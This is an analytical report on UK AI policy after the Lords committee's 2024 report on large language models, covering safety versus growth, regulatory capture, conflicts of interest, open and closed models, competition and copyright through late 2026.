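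Baroness Stowell returned to the balance between risk and opportunity on 21 November 2024, when she opened the debate on the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report. She told peers that "the greatest danger lies in failing to seize the opportunities" of AI. She said that a country that looked only at managing risks would fall behind bolder competitors. She cited an estimate that France had spent €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60 per cent more than the UK, and criticised Labour for cancelling the Edinburgh supercomputer.

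The committee had asked for more work on everyday harms as well as a more positive vision, and it had never ranked missed opportunities above every other danger. Stowell still wanted action on those harms, and she warned that autonomous systems made early warning signs more important. But her main concern had moved from a government preoccupied with catastrophe to one that lacked ambition.

Her comparison with France supports the complaint about ambition, since it implies British spending of about €4.5 billion, well below the French figure. It does not show that concern about safety caused the gap, because a government can spend too little on both research and safety. It also does not show that lost growth would be worse than a major AI accident.

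Peers from the governing Labour Party supported the call for a more positive vision. Lord Knight of Weymouth wanted ministers to publish one, as long as it also covered risk and safety. Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill, a member of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, welcomed the government's belief that AI could start an era of economic growth, and hoped ministers would therefore welcome the committee's recommendations.

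### The Conservative response

In its response, the Conservative government denied that its policy was unbalanced. It said that getting the balance right was already "a key priority", and pointed to new measures such as a forum of leading businesses and a £7.4 million pilot fund for AI training. It agreed that the AI Safety Institute needed a range of skills, and said that the institute had worked with ethicists and social researchers and would appoint more people with such expertise. This partly met the committee's recommendation to include ethicists and social scientists as advisers.

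Donelan wrote to Stowell on 16 May that policy already matched much of what the committee wanted. She cited the government's reply to the White Paper consultation, which had appeared in February 2024, the same month as the committee's report. Ministers could hardly have redesigned their approach around the report that quickly, so the agreement, though real, is poor evidence that the committee changed anything.

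### Labour's turn to growth

Labour went much further in the direction the committee had recommended. According to Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Keir Starmer, prime minister from July 2024, made growth his central aim and repeatedly said it would depend partly on AI. In January 2025 his government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Its 50 recommendations dealt largely with computing power, data, skills and the use of AI across the economy.

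The plan resembles the committee's advice, but there is little evidence that the committee caused it. Labour commissioned the plan in July 2024, four months before the Lords debated the report, and had its own political reasons to seek growth. By November, Stowell was calling the plan "long-awaited". The committee may have made the argument more familiar in Westminster, but this is difficult to measure. The influence Stowell claimed in the Lords debate was on the government's AI risk register, which is a tool for managing danger.

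When the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In substance, this was closer to the opposite of the rebalancing the committee had wanted, since the committee had sought expertise "beyond security" at the institute and better protection against discrimination. The change could be mistaken for that rebalancing because the new name dropped "safety" while ministers talked about growth.

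Growth and national security continued to dominate policy. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, found that the government had focused on the benefits for growth, though it had also taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security. The joint committee's members were worried about discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. Labour had adopted the more popular half of the Lords committee's advice, but many of the everyday harms remained.

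### The position in late 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), his government moved AI strategy, public sector use of AI and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. It also created an AI Taskforce to run overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth and public services. The business department took over support for new technologies and innovative companies.

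Ball thought the reorganisation might spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could control it. A consultant who worked with the government told him that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers pressed ministers about funding and strategy. The committee had complained in 2024 about slow delivery and a lack of coherence, and moving officials between departments was unlikely to help with either in the short term.

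At first Burnham's ministers tried to balance safety and growth. In September Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked him to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government declined to back it that month, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. In October the AI minister called for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", and complained that there was too much doomerism in Westminster, according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

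Safety then returned to the top of the agenda. On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", where systems might improve themselves without human direction. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

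Burnham wanted AI to be the main subject of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four guardrails for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced models, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

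This is closer to Sunak's approach in 2023 than to Starmer's in 2025, and Burnham gave Sunak credit for founding the institute. Burnham had more evidence to act on than Sunak. He told Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee had recently reported on AI safety, that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of attacks involving AI in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham insisted that his message was not all "doom", and the new Cabinet committee is responsible for opportunities as well as safety.

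The change shows a disadvantage of waiting. The institute needed time to recruit experts and gain access to models, and Burnham could draw on its advice in 2026 because ministers had begun that work in 2023. This does not prove that the Lords committee was wrong in 2024, because a priority that is excessive one year can be sensible three years later.

The committee's warning about dependence on a few overseas companies also remains relevant. Before he spoke to MPs, Burnham phoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their research and how worried they were. He then asked AI companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help in testing their models.

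## Market power, regulatory capture and copyright

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were well placed to advise Burnham, but they also ran companies he might want to regulate. In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had warned that relying on AI companies for advice could lead to regulatory capture.

### How capture could happen

Companies might lobby for rules that suit them. Or officials who lack technical knowledge might take advice from a small group of people in industry and gradually adopt that group's assumptions. Limits on lobbying would not prevent this, because the officials would have asked for the advice themselves.

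Safety rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends it, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases open models, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to develop. If a set of safety tests cost $5 million, it would add 5 per cent to that figure, but 50 per cent to the cost of a $10 million model. A rule might also require something that only the developer of a closed model can do, such as withdrawing it after release. The committee wanted a power of recall, but it also insisted that safety tests must not create undue barriers, particularly for open access providers.

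Most of the evidence on regulatory capture concerned opportunity and motive. The government needed outside experts, and witnesses wanted it to exchange more staff with industry. In the US, technology companies were reportedly paying the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI policy. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had formed the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance. Large companies had also led many of the calls for safety tests.

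The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", which the evidence supports. The evidence was not enough to show that capture had already happened, because the committee did not identify a British rule that a company had shaped to its advantage, and there were few binding AI rules.

### Witnesses with something to gain

Several of the warnings came from organisations that wanted open models to flourish. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, said that large AI businesses must not be allowed to form a "government-protected cartel" because of speculative risks. As an investor in new companies, it gains when they can enter a market easily. Stability AI and OpenUK, which represents the open technology industry, also had a stake in the outcome. Microsoft and Google said they supported open technology but wanted more guardrails on powerful open models, which compete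 with the closed models they build or finance.

Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor of machine learning, also saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", although he took the security concerns about open models seriously. He worried that leaving large technology companies in control would amount to "autocracy by the back door". His professorship is named after DeepMind, so his criticism of closed systems did not obviously serve his own interests.

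In the November 2024 debate, recorded in Hansard, Baroness Stowell warned against capture by established companies. She also relied on industry opinion in the same speech, saying that many American technology firms and investors had praised Britain's use of existing regulators. Their praise is useful information, but companies that prefer light regulation are likely to favour this approach.

To guard against capture, the committee wanted DSIT and regulators to measure how new rules affected competition and have people systematically challenge draft policies. It also wanted better technical training for officials and public consultation on proposed standards. When members asked Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, what his department was doing, he talked about removing barriers for smaller companies but offered no new governance measures.

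The government's response, which Donelan sent in spring 2024, dealt only with conflicts of interest, which everyone who joined the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare. In her reply on 2 May, Stowell said that protection against capture "needs to go beyond declaring interests". Donelan answered that the government had hired its own technical experts, including people from leading AI companies, "without compromising our impartiality". In-house experts make officials less dependent on outside advice, but if they come from the same few companies, they may bring the same assumptions. Donelan did not promise the checks the committee had proposed.

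### Ian Hogarth's investments

When Hogarth took charge of the AI taskforce in June 2023, he had investments in companies that its work might affect. Stowell raised this at the inquiry's first hearing that September, though she said some conflict of interest was inevitable when people came from industry. Hogarth said he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, and had agreed to sell some of his shares. The job was unpaid, and he called the sales "reasonably expensive". Stowell suggested that DSIT publish the steps it had taken, and he welcomed the idea.

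Stowell wrote to Munby, who ran the department under Donelan, on 22 September to ask for details. Munby replied in October that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive. She offered a meeting instead, and the committee later discussed the matter with her in private.

The committee said there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy, but it complained about the lack of public information. It wanted the government to describe the safeguards for people in prominent AI roles, and to confirm within six months of an appointment that they were in place. For Hogarth, the deadline would have been December 2023.

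The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after his appointment. In the February 2025 update, four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He had sold his shares in the first three, and in Faculty, an AI company outside the scope. The sale prices were based on the shares' value in June 2023, so that he would not profit from anything that happened after he took the job. He had also arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI, and he stayed out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.

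These safeguards look thorough. Hogarth's holdings also don't suggest a simple bias towards open or closed models, since Anthropic builds closed models and Stability AI releases open ones. But for more than a year the department gave the public no way to judge this. At the September hearing, Brooks of Stability AI sat on the same panel as Hogarth and welcomed his appointment. Nothing suggests that Hogarth's investment in Stability AI influenced either man's evidence, but readers of the transcript would have benefited from knowing about it.

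Stowell praised the publication of the interests in November 2024. However, a published register may be incomplete. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role* reported that DSIT had omitted some of the AI interests of Matt Clifford, who wrote Labour's AI plan, from his public register. The department said that Clifford had declared all relevant interests to it and that it had made arrangements to manage possible conflicts.

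### Open and closed models

Hogarth told the committee about the trade-offs between open and closed models. With a closed model, outsiders often cannot find out what data the developer used. A company with a successful model can spend the income on a better one and move further ahead, and a government that uses the model may have to send sensitive data to a private company. An open model avoids this, but its developer cannot recall it. Hogarth also warned against assuming that companies release open models out of generosity, because they sometimes give a product away to weaken a competitor.

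Brooks agreed with much of this and said that Britain did not have to choose. He also said that open models can make it unclear who should prevent harm, because one company may train the model, another may modify it and a third may build the product that people use.

The committee sided with neither open nor closed models. It thought that releasing powerful models without guardrails could be dangerous, but that a market with only closed models would concentrate power and leave customers dependent on a few suppliers. It also had economic reasons to want both. About 88 per cent of the UK's roughly 3,170 AI companies were micro or small businesses, and many could build on open models more cheaply than they could train their own. Britain was also home to Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers of closed models.

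The committee therefore asked ministers not to stifle "low-risk" open access providers. This requires judging in advance which models are low-risk. Camrose said he would strongly favour open models if they stayed at their current level, but he was worried about the next generation. A mistaken judgement is harder to correct when the model is open, which strengthens the case for testing before release. However, the cost of testing may fall most heavily on small open developers. The government agreed that open models had an important role and promised that any new rules would be "nuanced, targeted", which Stowell welcomed.

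The committee expected that over the next three years open models would multiply and would suit people who did not need the most advanced systems. It thought they were unlikely to outclass the best closed models across a broad set of benchmarks in that time.

The forecast was correct as of December 2026, with about two months left. The strongest public models were closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open models were some months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models on one index. In the US, the chairs of two congressional committees found that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House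 chairmen* (2026). But a gap of only months does little for security, because abilities that one company restricts today may soon appear in an open model that nobody can withdraw.

### Competition as an aim of policy

Brooks told the committee that weak competition policy had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He wanted the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee adopted the part about competition but left out "open innovation", in keeping with its refusal to favour open models. Under such an objective, officials drafting a safety standard would have to consider which companies could afford to meet it.

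In a letter to Kemi Badenoch, then the business secretary, Stowell (2023) pointed out that the committee had regularly called for a law on digital markets. Ministers cited that law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, in their response. It would give the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) new powers over technology companies with entrenched market power. Donelan added that competition was already a core aim of the government's plan for digital regulation.

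The CMA's new powers did not fully meet the committee's request. They apply once a company has become dominant, but the committee also wanted officials to avoid helping companies become dominant through badly designed AI rules.

Parliament passed the bill in May 2024, and the new regime began in January 2025. That October the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search and search advertising, according to the UK government's *Dame Chi Onwurah Tech Sovereignty Letter Response*. The regulator is therefore using its powers, but this designation concerns the market for search, not AI models.

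In November 2024 Stowell said that the owners of the most powerful models must not be able to "throttle" the smaller companies that build products on them. She also objected to the technology secretary's suggestion that governments should treat technology companies like nation states. In his reply, also in Hansard, the science minister, Lord Vallance, pointed to the new competition law, but he presented more than £10 billion of investment from Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Google as a success for Britain. Seeking investment from such companies may make it harder for the government to confront them.

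By then Stowell's committee had also opened its inquiry into the growth of British AI and creative technology companies. Competition rules can keep a market open, but Britain gains less from this if its own companies cannot grow large enough to compete.

### The dispute over training data

UK copyright law has an exception for text and data mining (using computers to find patterns in large collections of material), but only for non-commercial research. Other users need a licence unless another exception applies. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office proposed to allow commercial mining of any kind. The Lords committee criticised the plan in an earlier report on the creative industries, and ministers dropped it. They then asked the office to bring rightsholders and AI companies together to agree a voluntary code by summer 2023.

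Publishers and developers still disagreed sharply over copyright when the committee examined language models. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association said that developers were infringing copyright on a massive scale, and that the output of some models showed they had used pirated books. The *Financial Times* said that developers could obtain its articles legally but had chosen not to. OpenAI replied that copyright law "does not forbid training", and that nobody could build a leading model without copyrighted material. Microsoft argued that copyright does not cover ideas, so a company should not need a licence to analyse works that it can lawfully read.

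The legal dispute is partly about which steps count as copying. A finished model contains statistical patterns drawn from its training data, not a library of books, but developers may have to copy books at least temporarily to train it. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property specialist at Brunel University, told the committee that UK law covers electronic storage and that the exception for temporary copies is too narrow to cover language models. In her view, developers could infringe copyright even if the finished model contained no copies. She also rejected comparisons between training a model and a person reading a book, because the developer's purpose is commercial.

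The committee did not decide whether training was lawful, but it said it was unfair for companies to use other people's work commercially without permission or payment. On this question it took a side, as it had refused to do on open models. It also criticised ministers for waiting for the courts, since Rob Sherman of Meta thought the cases could take a decade or more. By then the practice might be normal. It made several proposals:

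- The government should say whether the law protects rightsholders well enough, and prepare to legislate if the talks had failed by spring 2024.
- Rightsholders should be able to check whether developers have used their work.
- Developers should reveal whether their web crawlers collect data for AI training.
- The government should help create large licensed datasets, and use its own purchasing to encourage good practice.

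The proposal on crawlers connects copyright with market power. The newspaper publisher DMG Media said it was not always clear whether a crawler was gathering pages for a search engine or for AI training. Publishers were therefore reluctant to block some large companies' crawlers, because search brings them a significant share of their revenue.

Licensing faced two objections. The IP Federation said it was "not feasible for large scale AI", although the committee noted that some businesses reportedly offered access to trillions of words. Camrose pointed out that a developer who wanted to infringe copyright could easily train a model in another country. A British law alone would not stop that, but the committee hoped that attractive licensed data would give developers less reason to leave.

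### Stowell's objection to an opt-out

In spring 2024 the government admitted the talks had failed. It said that copying protected work requires a licence or an exception, but while cases were before the courts it would not say how this applied to AI training. Stowell called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". She contrasted a "failed series of roundtables" with the money and prime ministerial attention the AI Safety Institute received. She also argued that ministers could promise to clarify the law without interfering in any court case. The Publishers Association also found no "tangible commitments" in the response, according to The Bookseller's *PA boss slams government response to Lords AI report*. Donelan accepted that the law might need clarifying but gave no timetable.

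Stowell's committee continued to examine the unauthorised use of data in an inquiry into the future of news, which opened in January 2024. UK Parliament's *The future of news* includes letters that the *Financial Times* and Google sent her in autumn 2024.

In the November 2024 debate, Stowell discussed an opt-out, which would let developers use copyrighted work unless the owner objected. The committee had been willing to consider this, provided that creators could fully exercise their rights. Stowell said she would be disappointed if ministers proposed an opt-out without a transparency framework and a way to enforce it. Owners cannot rely on an objection if they cannot find out whether developers respected it. Even if they found out that a developer had ignored it, their only remedy was a risky court case against a much richer opponent, probably for a small payout. Vallance promised a formal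 consultation.

### Copyright policy from 2024 to late 2026

The consultation opened on 17 December 2024, and the government's preferred option was an opt-out. It had received 11,520 responses by the time it closed in February 2025, according to Wilkins's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (2026). SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026) noted that most of the creative industries rejected the plan.

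The dispute then held up the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which passed back and forth between the Commons and the Lords. Under the compromise described in Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), the government had to publish a report on the use of copyrighted work in AI development and an economic assessment of its four policy options by 18 March 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not settle whether developers need permission to train their models on copyrighted work.

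The courts did not settle the copyright question either. Getty Images sued Stability AI, and the High Court gave judgment on 4 November 2025. Both companies had given evidence to the Lords committee, which warned in 2024 that such cases might be decided on narrow grounds. DLA Piper (2026) noted that many of the most interesting claims had been dropped at trial and that any appeal was probably many months away.

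Under Stowell's successor, Baroness Keeley, the committee published a further report shortly before the March 2026 deadline. In its own report, published on 18 March, the government no longer preferred an opt-out, to which Stowell had objected, but it did not choose a replacement. According to Osborne Clarke, all the options were still under consideration, and ministers planned to gather more evidence on transparency, licensing and enforcement. The protections Stowell wanted were still not law.

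In August, *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026) made the case for musicians to the new prime minister. The same month, the government responded to *Protect creators' rights* (Phelan), a petition asking for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they had used. Ministers agreed that greater transparency could help rightsholders, but committed only to examining best practice as part of a wider review.

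On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister for creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she said the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take. She asked when it would open the consultation it had planned for the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance. She also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.
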